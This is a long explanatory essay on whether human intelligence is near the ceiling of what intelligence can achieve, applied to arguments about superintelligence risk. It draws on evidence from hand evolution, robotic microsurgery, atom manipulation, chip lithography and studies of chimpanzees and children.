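# Is human intelligence near the ceiling of what intelligence can achieve?

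## The argument and its premises

Many arguments about the danger of advanced artificial intelligence assume that greater intelligence brings power over less intelligent beings. Humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees, and humans now decide what happens to the forests that chimpanzees live in. By the same reasoning, a machine that exceeded humans by as much as humans exceed chimpanzees would decide what happens to humans. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to far surpass any person's intellectual activities could design still better machines, and so leave human intelligence far behind. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a machine a superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. This report uses the term for a system that greatly exceeds the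 best humans in nearly all kinds of thinking. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes these passages from Good and Bostrom and criticises the picture of intelligence behind them.

The assumption may be false. An ability can be very useful up to some level, after which further increases add almost nothing, and humans may already have most of the benefits that intelligence can provide.

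In July 2023, a participant in a LessWrong thread for beginners' questions raised this doubt by asking what reason anyone has to believe that humans are not already close to exhausting the gains from intelligence. LessWrong is a discussion site that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, and the thread invited questions that people feared would sound dumb. leillustrations and Stampy (2023), in *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones) [July 2023]*, posted the same invitation on a sister site, the Effective Altruism Forum, on 19 July. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of what a human mind can do.)

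The participant granted that humans dominate the earth and chimpanzees do not, but asked how anyone knows that more intelligence would keep adding power at that rate. More dexterity apparently would not. Chimpanzees use their thumbs clumsily and humans have remade the planet with nimble hands, yet a robot with a thousand perfectly nimble hands does not sound like a threat to anyone's existence. The participant also imagined a universe consisting of one white room full of children's building blocks, where a superintelligent robot could do little that a human could not. The participant conceded that AI could still be very dangerous or very useful if intelligence has a ceiling, but said a ceiling would count against runaway self-improvement and perhaps against a machine outwitting humanity as a whole.

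The participant also considered the obvious objection that physics allows things humans have not yet managed. The participant's example was fission, but fusion power fits better, since humans have run fission reactors since the 1940s. The participant answered that a foreseeable gain would not surprise anyone. People would first try to get it from weaker AI systems, and if that failed, they could treat any attempt at it by a stronger system as a warning sign. The participant therefore widened the question to whether humans have either collected the gains from intelligence or can at least foresee them. On this view, the worlds to fear are those with discoveries that nobody foresees, and the participant suggested as candidates some way of hacking human minds, a millionfold speed-up of computing, and nanotechnology.

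That amendment makes the claim much easier to defend but also weakens it. If humans can describe a gain but cannot yet obtain it, they still lack it, and someone else could obtain it first. The proposed examples of unforeseen gains have also been discussed for decades. Whether humans are near a ceiling depends on what they have actually achieved.

The reasoning starts from a general truth about abilities, passes through one ability that humans seem to have exhausted, and arrives at a suspicion about intelligence:

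1. An ability pays only until its owner runs out of possibilities for using it.
2. Nimbleness of hand is such an ability, and humans have taken nearly everything it offers.
3. Intelligence may be another, with humans near the end of what it offers.
4. The gap between chimpanzees and humans does not show otherwise.
5. So superintelligence may add little to what humans can already achieve.

The first premise is nearly true by definition. Its importance depends on how many possibilities the world holds, and a room of blocks holds far fewer than a planet. If the premise about hands is right, one important ability stops gaining new uses at about the human level, which shows that this can happen. It doesn't show that this has happened to intelligence, so the third premise and the conclusion both need the word "may".

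The premise about chimpanzees instead serves to rebut the main evidence on the other side. *How Smart Are Humans?* sets out the standard version of the opposing argument. That reasoning goes that humans build computers and send things into space, and other animals cannot, so possible intelligence must cover a wide range. It would be surprising if humans were at the top of that range, and nothing about the human level would slow AI down, so AI should soon far surpass humans. The same post then doubts the starting point, because people who grew up among animals, without human company, do not seem obviously better than animals at solving problems. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that human dominance over chimpanzees is a sample of one. Chimpanzees live alongside lions and leopards, but they neither dominate these cats nor reshape the land to keep them out, and the cats quite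 often kill them.

Both objections are reasons to be wary of inferring a general law from a single pair of species, but they don't suggest that the gains stop at the human level. If the step from chimpanzee to human is weak evidence about higher levels of intelligence, it is equally weak evidence for a ceiling.

### What "near the ceiling" could mean

Returns to intelligence are how much more an agent achieves for a given increase in its intelligence, other things equal. Headroom is the difference between the best human result on a task and the best result any mind could get. If *R*(*x*) is the result that a mind of intelligence *x* gets on a task, *h* is the intelligence of the best human, and *M* is the best possible result, then the returns at the human level are the slope of *R* at *h*, and the headroom is *M* − *R*(*h*). A machine's lead over the best human on that task cannot exceed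 the headroom, however intelligent the machine becomes.

The slope describes the next small step and the headroom describes all the remaining steps together, and either can be large when the other is small. Results might be flat just above the human level and climb again later, once a mind can grasp as a whole some problem that no human can. Or they might climb steeply at the human level and stop just above it. *Why do People Think Intelligence Will be "Easy"?* gives a numerical illustration in which a predictor's accuracy rises over equal steps from 6.25 per cent to 12.5, then 25, then 50. Each step brings twice the gain of the one before, but from 50 per cent accuracy can double only once more, to the maximum of 100. Extrapolating from the early steps would give badly wrong predictions about the later ones. The post leaves open how far this applies to kinds of thinking other than prediction.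 It still fairly challenges believers in superintelligence to explain why they are confident that returns, which must diminish somewhere, will do so only far above the human peak.

Even when little room for improvement remains in points or percentages, the remaining gain may also have large consequences. Where rivals compete for one prize, a small advantage may decide who wins it, as when a sprinter takes the gold medal by a hundredth of a second.

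A ceiling could have any of three causes, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

One is a limit of minds, a point beyond which no mind can think better, whatever the task. The AI researcher François Chollet has argued for such a limit in posts that Asia Times quotes. He calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and compares raising it to making a ball rounder, where others imagine making a tower taller. The rounder a ball already is, the less further sanding can improve it. But Chollet says that smart individuals are not quite at the bound, and that machines would have advantages besides intelligence, such as greater processing speed.

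A limit of the task is the best result that any mind could get in a given task or environment. For adding up a restaurant bill, the limit is the correct total. A child may get it wrong, but most adults get it right, and the greatest mathematician can do no better. We cannot infer from this what the mathematician could do with a harder problem.

A limit from other inputs is a point at which a lack of materials, time, data or permission holds results back, rather than a lack of thinking. A baker with flour for one loaf can bake only one, however clever the baker is. This limit changes with the inputs, and intelligence may help to obtain more of them, as when a clever baker finds more flour.

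The line between the last two depends on how one states the task. "Bake as much as you can from this bag" has the shortage built into it, while "feed the village" does not. The imagined room of blocks is an entire universe with a shortage of materials built into it. This matters for the argument because ceilings are easiest to prove for small closed tasks, and the conclusion is about an open world. The existence of a best possible result in a simple game does not show that no mind could think better than ours. Better thinking could also still help people plan experiments, even though the experiments take months.

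### A modest reading and a strong one

The 2023 comment was a question that can be read modestly, as suggesting that nobody has shown that large gains remain, or strongly, as suggesting that few gains remain. People who find the comparison with hands persuasive can move from the modest claim to the strong one within a sentence, but the two require different evidence.

The modest reading is a claim about the current evidence. Its defenders have to show that each argument for large remaining gains fails, but they don't have to establish anything about the world beyond human reach. An opponent has to identify important tasks on which something has beaten the best humans by a wide margin, or on which the best possible result is known to be far above what humans achieve and better thinking would close the gap. One isolated task would not be enough. Calculators, for example, have long been better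 than people at arithmetic, but that alone doesn't show whether large gains remain in science or strategy.

The strong reading is a claim about the world itself, and it is harder to defend. Its defender needs to estimate how much room for improvement remains across many tasks that matter. These estimates must rest on something other than human performance, or they will put the ceiling at the human level by default. It would also help to show that returns flatten at the top of the human range. If the ablest scientists achieved no more than merely able ones, a nearby ceiling would be one natural explanation. Another participant in the thread thought the evidence points the other way, since people still benefit from being smarter than others, which gives a rough idea of how much extra intelligence helps near the human level. The same participant allowed that this benefit might vanish a little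 higher, say at the equivalent of an IQ of 250. A person's difficulty in picturing any further gain counts for very little, since a chimpanzee could not have pictured an aeroplane.

Someone who accepts only the modest reading should be unsure how far intelligence can exceed the human level. That reading doesn't justify confidence that little room is left, and the difference matters a lot to anyone planning around powerful AI.

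### Whether "smarter" names a single scale

Comparing levels of intelligence assumes that intelligence is a single quantity, which the technology writer Kevin Kelly disputes in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017). He says that technical people tend to follow Bostrom in drawing intelligence as one line, like loudness in decibels, with a small animal at the low end and a genius at the high end. This makes it very easy to imagine intelligence increasing further. Kelly holds that intelligence has many dimensions and that the phrase "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. He adds that these dimensions are not infinite, and that intelligence is only one factor in progress. These two further claims are closer to the argument for a ceiling than his main point is, since the first suggests that minds themselves are limited and the second that other inputs limit progress. *Multiple Intelligences, and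 Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, calls his case unconvincing and states that machine intelligence will almost certainly surpass ours eventually.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, both philosophers, make the more careful case against a single scale. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and any way of counting and weighting them is arbitrary. If someone divides thinking into types of task, weights each type, and calculates that a system has intelligence 3.56, another scheme that is about equally plausible will give the same system a very different score. Seeing the shapes of objects in a cluttered room and solving a verbal puzzle both take intelligence, but it is not clear that they draw on any single underlying capacity. IQ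 tests do not provide a single scale either, because a high score may go along with wider abilities in humans, but language models can score above the human average without having those abilities.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be what they call strange intelligence, superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, with errors that few humans would make. They would drop the progression from narrow AI through general AI to superintelligence. They think humans will probably keep some advantages over machines as long as machines are built differently from us. If they are right, a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense may never arrive, for reasons unrelated to any ceiling on intelligence.

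Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to be lethal, accept much of this. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer no. They grant that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power and that capabilities can hit bottlenecks and plateaus. But they point out that animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, and humans are still plainly far ahead of chimpanzees. They conclude that these complications give no reason to expect a limit near the human range. This is a good reply to the charge of meaninglessness. It is less effective against someone who doubts that the chimpanzee case generalises, and Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that a similar gap could open above us.

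The question about the ceiling still makes sense because two minds can sometimes be compared without a scale. If one mind does at least as well as the other on every task and better on at least one, it scores at least as high under any system of weights, including the one that produced 3.56. Mathematicians call such a ranking a partial order because it can leave some pairs unranked. Here, those are the pairs in which each mind does better at something, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection applies fully to them. Bostrom's definition nearly meets the condition for a clear ranking, but "virtually all" domains leaves room for humans to do better in a few.

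Headroom can be defined without an overall scale of intelligence, because it is the gap between the best human result and the best possible result on the same task. Returns to intelligence are harder to define, because "a given increase" assumes that intelligence is a quantity. Specifying the increase, such as twice the working memory or ten times the speed, solves this problem. The question of how close humans are to the ceiling then becomes many questions, and humans may be near the ceiling in some tasks and far below it in others. A strange intelligence would matter a great deal even if it excelled at only a few tasks, provided that those tasks have a lot of headroom and give power to whoever does them best.

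## What better hands would gain

The imagined robot with a thousand nimble hands sounds harmless, so the participant concluded that humans have already gained nearly everything dexterity can provide.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the robot's harmlessness, because an ability can bring large benefits without endangering anyone's existence. If sewing twice as finely let surgeons save more patients, the extra dexterity would be useful without making the surgeons a threat. The imagined robot tests whether dexterity alone brings dominance, but to find out whether dexterity has stopped bringing benefits, we have to look at work too fine for human hands. The comparison also assumes that better hands helped humans get so far ahead of chimpanzees, and the anatomical evidence for that is mixed.

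### How human and chimpanzee hands differ

The human thumb is long compared with the fingers. *The evolution of human and ape hand proportions* (Almécija, Smaers and Jungers, 2015) compared thumb length with ring finger length in 270 monkeys, apes and humans. The human range lay entirely above that of the living apes. A long thumb lets a person press its pad squarely against the pad of the index finger, which is how people hold a needle.

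But two kinds of monkey, capuchins and geladas, overlapped with humans on this measure, and neither has transformed the planet. (The sample included only eleven capuchins and five geladas.) Almécija and colleagues also reconstructed how the hands evolved. Chimpanzees' fingers grew longer after their ancestors split from ours, probably because they hung from branches, while human proportions changed little. The long human thumb almost certainly came before regular stone toolmaking. Our ancestors therefore had roughly modern hand proportions long before they became dominant.

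A thumb must also press hard, which depends on torque, the turning effect of a muscle on a joint. Torque is the muscle's force multiplied by its leverage, or how far from the joint the force acts. In *Biomechanics of the human thumb and the evolution of dexterity*, Karakostis, Haeufle and colleagues (2021) calculated the torque of the *opponens pollicis*, a muscle at the base of the thumb that swings it towards the palm and fingers. They scanned the thumb bones of five recent humans and five chimpanzees, marked where the muscle attaches, and took the muscle's size from earlier dissections.

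The chimpanzees' torque was about 44 per cent of the humans'. An earlier experiment on dead hands had found 39 per cent. The muscle's cross-section averages 1.55 square centimetres in chimpanzees and 2.63 in humans. In the model, force is proportional to cross-section, so the chimpanzee muscle pulls with 59 per cent of the human force. It also has only about three quarters of the human leverage (0.44 divided by 0.59). The model covers one muscle in one still posture, so it can't measure dexterity as a whole.

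Karakostis and colleagues ran the same model on fossils and found that efficient, human-like thumbs appeared about two million years ago. *Homo naledi*, a small-brained relative of ours that lived in South Africa roughly 300,000 years ago, had them too, but nobody has found tools with its remains. Tools may still turn up, but so far an efficient thumb doesn't seem to guarantee a technology that lasts.

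Chimpanzees can also do more with their hands than the comparison suggests. *Protracted development of stick tool use skills extends into adulthood* (Malherbe, Samuni and colleagues, 2024) reports that chimpanzees use every grip described in humans, including pressing pad against pad. The researchers filmed 70 wild chimpanzees in Côte d'Ivoire using sticks to get at food, 1,460 times in all. By the age of six, the animals mostly used grips in which two or three fingers guide the stick independently, and these grips worked well. But they reached adult skill at extracting hidden larvae only after the age of fifteen. The researchers attribute the delay to learning how to use the stick, since the young chimpanzees could already hold it.

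### How much of dexterity is in the brain

Hands also need fine control from the nervous system. In humans and some other primates, nerve cells in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, connect directly to the spinal nerve cells that drive the hand muscles. Lemon (2019), in *Recent advances in our understanding of the primate corticospinal system*, describes this direct connection as unique to dexterous primates and probably most advanced in humans. *Role of Direct vs. Indirect Pathways from the Motor Cortex* reviews evidence from injuries that leave the bones and muscles of the hand intact. A stroke that damages the fibres running down from the cortex badly impairs a patient's ability to move the fingers separately, and cutting the main bundle of these fibres in the brainstem permanently impairs monkeys' dexterity. Recordings in *Primate dexterous hand movements are controlled by functionally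 distinct premotoneuronal systems* indicate that older, indirect routes through the spinal cord also contribute, so the direct connection is only part of the explanation.

Nobody can move one finger without moving the others slightly, according to *Evolution, biomechanics, and neurobiology converge to explain selective finger motor control* (Xu, Mawase and Schieber, 2024). Tendons and skin tie the fingers together, but the other fingers also exert force when people press one finger against a hard surface, and even when they use muscles that each serve only one finger. Xu and colleagues infer that much of this unwanted force comes from the nervous system. Several days of training reduce it, so an ordinary person's finger control can improve somewhat without any change in their bones.

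Nobody has worked out how much of the difference between human and chimpanzee dexterity is due to the nerves. That would require measuring how independently chimpanzees can move their fingers, but according to Xu and colleagues, researchers have measured this only in humans and macaque monkeys.

A comparison across many species suggests that the evolution of hands is hard to separate from that of brains. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand*, examined 95 living and fossil primates and found that species with relatively longer thumbs tend to have larger brains. When they predicted thumb length from finger length alone, humans and nearly all their extinct relatives had surprisingly long thumbs. When they also accounted for brain size, the human thumb was about as long as expected for a primate. Thumb length was linked to the size of the neocortex,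 which includes the areas controlling skilled movement, but not to that of the cerebellum, which also helps coordinate movement. Primates that use tools did not have longer thumbs than those that don't.

The step from chimpanzee to human is a poor measure of how much dexterity helps by itself, because better hands came with larger brains. Some of the apparent benefit of nimble fingers may come from knowing what to do with them.

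### Work too fine for fingers

Surgery on very small vessels is a good place to look for further gains because the surgeon's hand is near its limit there. Treatment for breast cancer can damage the lymph vessels, which drain fluid from the tissues, and leave a patient with a painfully swollen arm. Surgeons can relieve the swelling by joining lymph vessels to small veins. The vessels are 0.3 to 0.8 millimetres across, and even a steady hand trembles by hundredths of a millimetre.

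van Mulken, Schols and colleagues (2020), in *First-in-human robotic supermicrosurgery using a dedicated microsurgical robot*, tested a machine that helps with this. The surgeon moves two joysticks shaped like forceps, and robotic arms repeat the movements on a smaller scale with the tremor filtered out. Twenty women took part. The surgeon operated on eight with the robot and on twelve by hand, after technical faults had forced two women's operations to go ahead without the machine.

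A join took 9 minutes on average by hand and 25 with the robot. Two surgeons who didn't know which method had been used rated the manual joins higher for quality, 4.0 against 3.2 on one scale and 4.0 against 3.4 on another, although their ratings agreed only fairly well. All the joins let fluid through. After three months, the two groups of patients did not differ significantly in swelling or in how much it limited their lives.

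One surgeon performed all these joins and was new to operating on patients with the robot. The time for a robotic join fell from 33 to 16 minutes over the trial, so with more practice the robotic joins might have caught up. Later reports are more favourable. Chen, Cheong and colleagues (2025), in *Robot-Assisted Lymph Node-to-Vein Anastomosis*, describe their first 22 operations with a newer robot and say that it improved precision, reduced fatigue and made a difficult skill easier to learn. Imholz, Zurfluh and colleagues (2026), in *The first total robotic-assisted lymphovenous anastomosis*, operated on two patients, using a robot both to free the vessels from the surrounding tissue and to join them.

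None of this shows that patients do better than they would in a skilled surgeon's bare hands. *Advancements in robotic assisted microsurgery* describes a woman whose symptom score fell from 52 to 10 in the year after a robotic operation. But in van Mulken and colleagues' trial, scores on the same questionnaire fell by about 41 per cent in three months whether or not the surgeon used the robot, so one patient's improvement is weak evidence that the robot helped. *Robotic-assisted lymphatic surgery for lymphedema*, a 2026 survey of the field, grades studies from I (strongest) to V. Among the most-cited papers, van Mulken and colleagues' two reports get a II, and the rest get a IV or a V.

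The surgical evidence therefore gives some support to the argument for a ceiling. For vessels of this size, hands steadier than a good surgeon's have not yet produced a measurable benefit to patients. Perhaps how patients do depends more on the state of the vessels than on the neatness of the stitches, and the limit would then come from the task itself.

Things are very different at smaller scales. In 1990 the IBM physicists Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer reported moving single atoms with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a sharp metal tip less than a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) above a surface. A small current leaks across the gap, and it changes so steeply with distance that the microscope can detect a single atom as a bump.

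Eigler and Schweizer cooled a nickel surface to about four degrees above absolute zero so that the xenon atoms on it would stay in place. They lowered the tip over an atom until the attraction between the two was strong enough to drag the atom sideways, moved the tip to the chosen place, and raised it, leaving the atom behind. With 35 atoms they spelled out "IBM" in letters five nanometres high. The letters had no practical use, but in 2012 a group in Australia used the same kind of microscope to put a single phosphorus atom in its intended place in a silicon crystal and made a working transistor, the tiny switch from which all computer chips are built.

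Chip lithography shows how much can be gained from finer work. A manufacturer coats a silicon disc with a light-sensitive material and projects a shrunken pattern onto it. Chemicals remove either the exposed or the unexposed parts of the coating, and further steps etch the silicon beneath or add new material. The manufacturer repeats this for dozens of layers to build up the circuit. The most advanced machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print lines about that wide.

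The first transistor, built in 1947, was made by hand and was big enough to hold between two fingers. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors. If a thousand hands each placed one transistor per second without a break, they would need about two and a half years to finish one chip. A factory makes dozens of these chips together on each silicon wafer. Nearly everything people now do with computers depends on arranging matter far more finely than fingers can.

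A defender of the comparison can object that lithography isn't an example of dexterity, because no hand takes part in it. If dexterity means only the nimbleness of hands about the size of ours, doing the jobs we now give to hands, then humans may well be near the ceiling. But that claim covers only one organ, and we have made enormous further gains by using other means to do what hands did, which was to arrange matter to suit us. The parallel claim about intelligence would be that human brains can't be improved much for the jobs they now do, which leaves open how much a different kind of thinker could gain.

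### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Manipulation must have a physical limit, since nobody can place half an atom. The best-known dispute over where that limit lies began with the engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed "assemblers" in *Engines of Creation* (1986). These machines, the size of large molecules, would build things by bringing reactive molecules together at chosen points. If they worked, people could make almost any stable structure with atomic precision.

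Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such machines were impossible, for two reasons. He called the first the problem of fat fingers. During a chemical reaction, about five to fifteen atoms move together in a space about a nanometre across. To control the reaction completely, a machine would have to hold each of them, but its fingers would also be made of atoms, and that many fingers wouldn't fit in the space. He called the second the problem of sticky fingers. The atom being moved would often bond to the finger, which then couldn't release it in the right place.

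Drexler answered that his assemblers didn't need fingers of this kind. A tool would hold one reactive molecule and press it against one site, and the ordinary forces between atoms would complete the reaction. He pointed to the ribosome, which has no fingers but builds proteins in living cells by joining smaller molecules in a set order. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Smalley accepted that something like a ribosome or an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said that enzymes need water and that chemistry in water can't produce materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler said his proposed machines would work without water, and each accused the other of missing the point.

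The evidence is divided. Eigler and Schweizer's xenon atoms did not stick to the tip, but xenon hardly bonds with anything, so it is an easy case. In 1999 Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee used a microscope tip to bond a carbon monoxide molecule to a single iron atom, again at a very low temperature. They made a chemical bond at a chosen place, as Drexler wanted, but this is far from building a machine that makes useful objects. Nobody has built a general assembler, and Smalley may be right that it is impossible.

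The argument about ceilings depends less on who was right than on how small the disputed objects were. An atom is more than a million times narrower than the thinnest vessels in van Mulken and colleagues' trial. Even if Smalley was right, and people can place some atoms one by one but can't fully control a reaction between them, that is still far finer control than the bare hand can manage. The headroom in manipulating matter was vast when people had only their fingers, and they have since used a good part of it.

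### A thousand hands as a workforce

The robot with a thousand perfect hands is still far beyond what engineers can build. Shaoshan Liu compares the best artificial parts with the human hand in Communications of the ACM's *Why Dexterous Hands Matter for Embodied AI*. Some of the parts are already better:

| | Human hand | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|
| Detail that a fingertip can feel | two points 2.8 to 3.5 mm apart | shapes of 0.03 to 0.1 mm |
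| Sensitivity to light forces | notices a change of about 0.16 N in a force of 1 N | typical error of about 0.026 N under good conditions |
| Strength of a fingertip grip | about 69 N between thumb and finger | a few dozen newtons per fingertip |
| Size of small objects in tests | pegs 7 mm wide, within seconds | often a centimetre or more |

A newton (N) is roughly the weight of a small apple. The figures for touch don't measure quite the same ability, since a human finger can feel much finer texture when it slides over a surface. Liu mainly argues that combining the good parts doesn't yet produce a good hand. A complete hand must sense, move, react within milliseconds and survive heavy use, and methods that work in simulation often fail on the real machine. Liu's figures date from about 2025, and the field is moving quickly. In surgery, at least, the robots of 2026 still copy a human operator's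 movements, and *Lymphovenous anastomosis*, a review from January 2026, describes even partial automation of joining vessels as a long-term prospect.

Suppose engineers solve all this. The robot's thousand hands would make five hundred pairs. Working day and night at ten times human speed, they would do the work of about 21,000 people on a forty-hour week, which is the workforce of a very large factory. Humanity has about sixteen billion hands, and the robot sounds harmless partly because it has so few.

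The rest depends on what directs the hands, because even perfect dexterity doesn't include a reason to use it. An experiment at OpenAI in 2019 separated dexterity from planning. A robot hand solved a Rubik's Cube. A standard computer program worked out which faces to turn, and a neural network trained in simulation moved the fingers. On the hardest scrambles, the hand finished only about one attempt in five, and in the others it dropped the cube or got stuck. A more nimble hand would have helped a great deal, but a more intelligent planner would hardly have helped because the program always had a correct solution.

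The thousand perfect hands, by contrast, would do nothing without a planner. With a dull one they could pick fruit, sew shirts or sort parcels, which would make their owner rich without threatening anyone. A good planner could use the same hands to run hundreds of laboratory experiments at once, and use the results to choose the next ones. It could also have them build machine tools, and then more hands. If a thousand hands could make another thousand in a year, and all of them kept copying themselves at that rate, there would be about a million after ten years and a billion after twenty. Shortages of metal, power or factory space might stop this growth early. The hands would not become any more nimble as they multiplied, and how far the growth went would depend heavily on the planner's designs.

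Let *R*(*d*, *x*) be the result that an agent with dexterity *d* and intelligence *x* achieves. The thought experiment raises *d* to infinity and leaves *x* about where it was. If *R* barely changes, returns to dexterity are low for an agent of that intelligence. But we can't infer from this what would happen if *x* rose, and more dexterity might start to improve results again once a better planner had finer work for the hands to do. The benefit of intelligence also depends on dexterity. A brilliant planner with no hands and no one to help could think of excellent experiments but never carry one out.

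### Tools that replace hands, and tools that replace thought

The most serious weakness of the comparison is that people use their hands to carry out a plan, but use intelligence to choose the plan and to design tools when hands can't do the work. People got from sewing to lithography without becoming more nimble. They worked out how light bends and how silicon conducts, then built machines that needed no fingers for the fine work. Whatever ceiling human hands had, people got past it by thinking. If thinking itself reached a ceiling, there is no obvious further ability they could use to get past it.

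The defender has a good reply, which is that tools replace thinking too. People write notes because they can't hold everything in their heads, and they use computers for calculations that would take a lifetime by hand. If the bare human brain is near its ceiling, humans may be able to get past that ceiling with tools, as they got past the limits of their fingers. They would then not need a superior mind, and such a mind might have little advantage over well-equipped humans.

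The reply makes the two cases more alike, but it also concedes a lot. If tools for thought let people achieve what they couldn't achieve before, then better thinking could bring gains that the unaided brain couldn't reach. A defender of the strong reading must say that people with their present tools have now achieved most of those gains too. The history of hands gives no reason to believe this, because tools kept extending what hands had begun, over a range of more than a million to one in size.

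The reply does offer some hope that humans would share in whatever gains remain, though how much hope depends on the tool. A lithography machine prints the pattern its owners give it, and a calculator does one small step in its user's plan. A machine that chose the plan would take over the job that people always kept when machines did the work of hands.

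## From chimpanzee to human

Wild chimpanzees use sticks skilfully to get food, but they have never made a needle, let alone a chip factory. Most people would say this is because humans are more intelligent. The standard argument for fearing superintelligence rests on that explanation and on the premise that the difference in brains was modest. If a modest change made one ape dominant and left its nearest relatives endangered, the argument goes, another change of about that size could produce something that dominates us.

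*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) reports that human brains are roughly three times as large as those of the other great apes, and that our last common ancestor with chimpanzees lived some six million years ago. A typical human brain fills about 1,350 cubic centimetres and a chimpanzee's about 400. Researchers have counted some 16 billion nerve cells in the human cortex and estimate that the chimpanzee's has six or seven billion. Mammals have existed for around 200 million years, so the change from that common ancestor to humans took about 3 per cent of mammalian history.

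The difference in results is much larger. More than eight billion humans are alive, compared with at most about 300,000 wild chimpanzees, a ratio of over 25,000 to one.

But a human adult has both a larger brain than a chimpanzee and the knowledge of thousands of earlier generations, and the argument assumes that the brain made the difference. Psychologists have tried to separate the two effects by comparing apes with children too young to have learned much from school or books.

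### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward as it was moved or judging which of two amounts was larger. Six concerned other individuals, such as following someone's gaze. If a larger brain simply improves thinking in general, the children should have done better on both kinds of task.

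| Per cent correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Finding a hidden reward from its noise | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Copying a solution someone has shown | 86 | 10 | 7 |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did far better on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from other people. Small children use these skills to learn what their group knows, and later they use them to learn mathematics and science.

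The tie between the children and the chimpanzees on the physical tasks is less informative than it looks. Participants could score by guessing on nine of the ten physical tasks but only two of the six social ones, which would have narrowed the gap in physical scores. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, so a toddler who matches them may far surpass them as her brain matures, whatever her culture teaches her. And the children did better on three of the four tasks about causes and worse only on the one with the stick. Herrmann and colleagues allow that the special human ability may be a grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

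Social skill doesn't produce technology by itself, either. Herrmann and colleagues mention that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones.

The larger human brain has not improved every ability. Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007), in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, taught six chimpanzees to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the hardest test, five numerals appeared for as little as 210 milliseconds, too briefly for the eyes to move around the screen, before white squares covered them. The chimpanzee then had to touch the squares in numerical order, which would happen by luck once in 120 attempts. Ayumu, a young male, got about 79 per cent right. Nine university students did much worse at that speed, although they did better than Ayumu's mother.

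Ayumu had practised for many sessions and the students had not practised at all, so this comparison is weak evidence that chimpanzees have better memories than we do, although many people took it that way. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009), two people became as accurate as Ayumu after practising. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* reports that Ayumu and another chimpanzee took about 0.7 seconds to respond to a set of four numerals, while untrained adults took between 1 and 1.5 seconds. One gifted chimpanzee and two practised people are too few to settle how the species compare, but none of these results suggests that humans owe their dominance to a better memory for what they have just seen.

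### Learning what nobody could invent

Learning from others matters most when knowledge builds up. Cumulative culture is knowledge that each generation inherits, improves and passes on, so it outgrows what one individual could invent. For example, nobody starting from a floating log could work out a modern ship alone.

In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) investigated what this process requires. They gave apes, monkeys and children a puzzle box with three stages, each of which continued from the last. Sliding a door released a poor reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide further still, to the best. The rewards were carrot, then apple, then grapes for the apes and monkeys, and increasingly large stickers for the children.

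Four groups of chimpanzees, 33 animals in all, had the box for 30 hours. One animal reached the last stage and four more reached the second. A group of capuchin monkeys had 53 hours, and only two got as far as the second stage. But 15 of 35 children aged three and four reached the last stage within two and a half hours. The children told each other which button to push, copied each other, and gave away 215 of the rewards they had won. No chimpanzee or capuchin voluntarily gave another any food. Every child who reached the last stage had copied, been taught or been given a reward, and Dean and colleagues concluded that the children succeeded because of this social behaviour.

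The earlier study had tested children only in groups. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Skills and motivations underlying children’s cumulative cultural learning*, gave the same box to 35 children one at a time, for up to 20 minutes each. Nine reached the last stage, compared with 15 in the groups, a difference that could be due to chance. Being in a group seems mainly to have helped children get started, since 19 of the lone children never completed the first stage, compared with 8 in the groups. Some researchers count any gradual improvement through learning from others as cumulative culture, and the box still tests for that, but it doesn't meet the stricter definition used here because a young child can solve it alone.

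The results for children tested alone are also evidence against culture explaining the whole difference between the species. A quarter of these children did in 20 minutes what only one of 33 chimpanzees did in 30 hours, even though the chimpanzees had companions to watch. Part of the children's lead may still be cultural, because British children grow up with buttons and dials.

Chimpanzees can learn difficult things from each other, though. van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, worked with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. They installed a machine that released peanuts if an animal fetched a wooden ball, pulled out a drawer, held it open while putting the ball into a hole, and pushed the drawer back. For three months the balls lay nearby and nobody succeeded, although each group once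 broke the lid off and helped itself. (Thieves later stole many of the recordings from this period, so the evidence for hundreds of failed attempts rests partly on what the researchers saw.)

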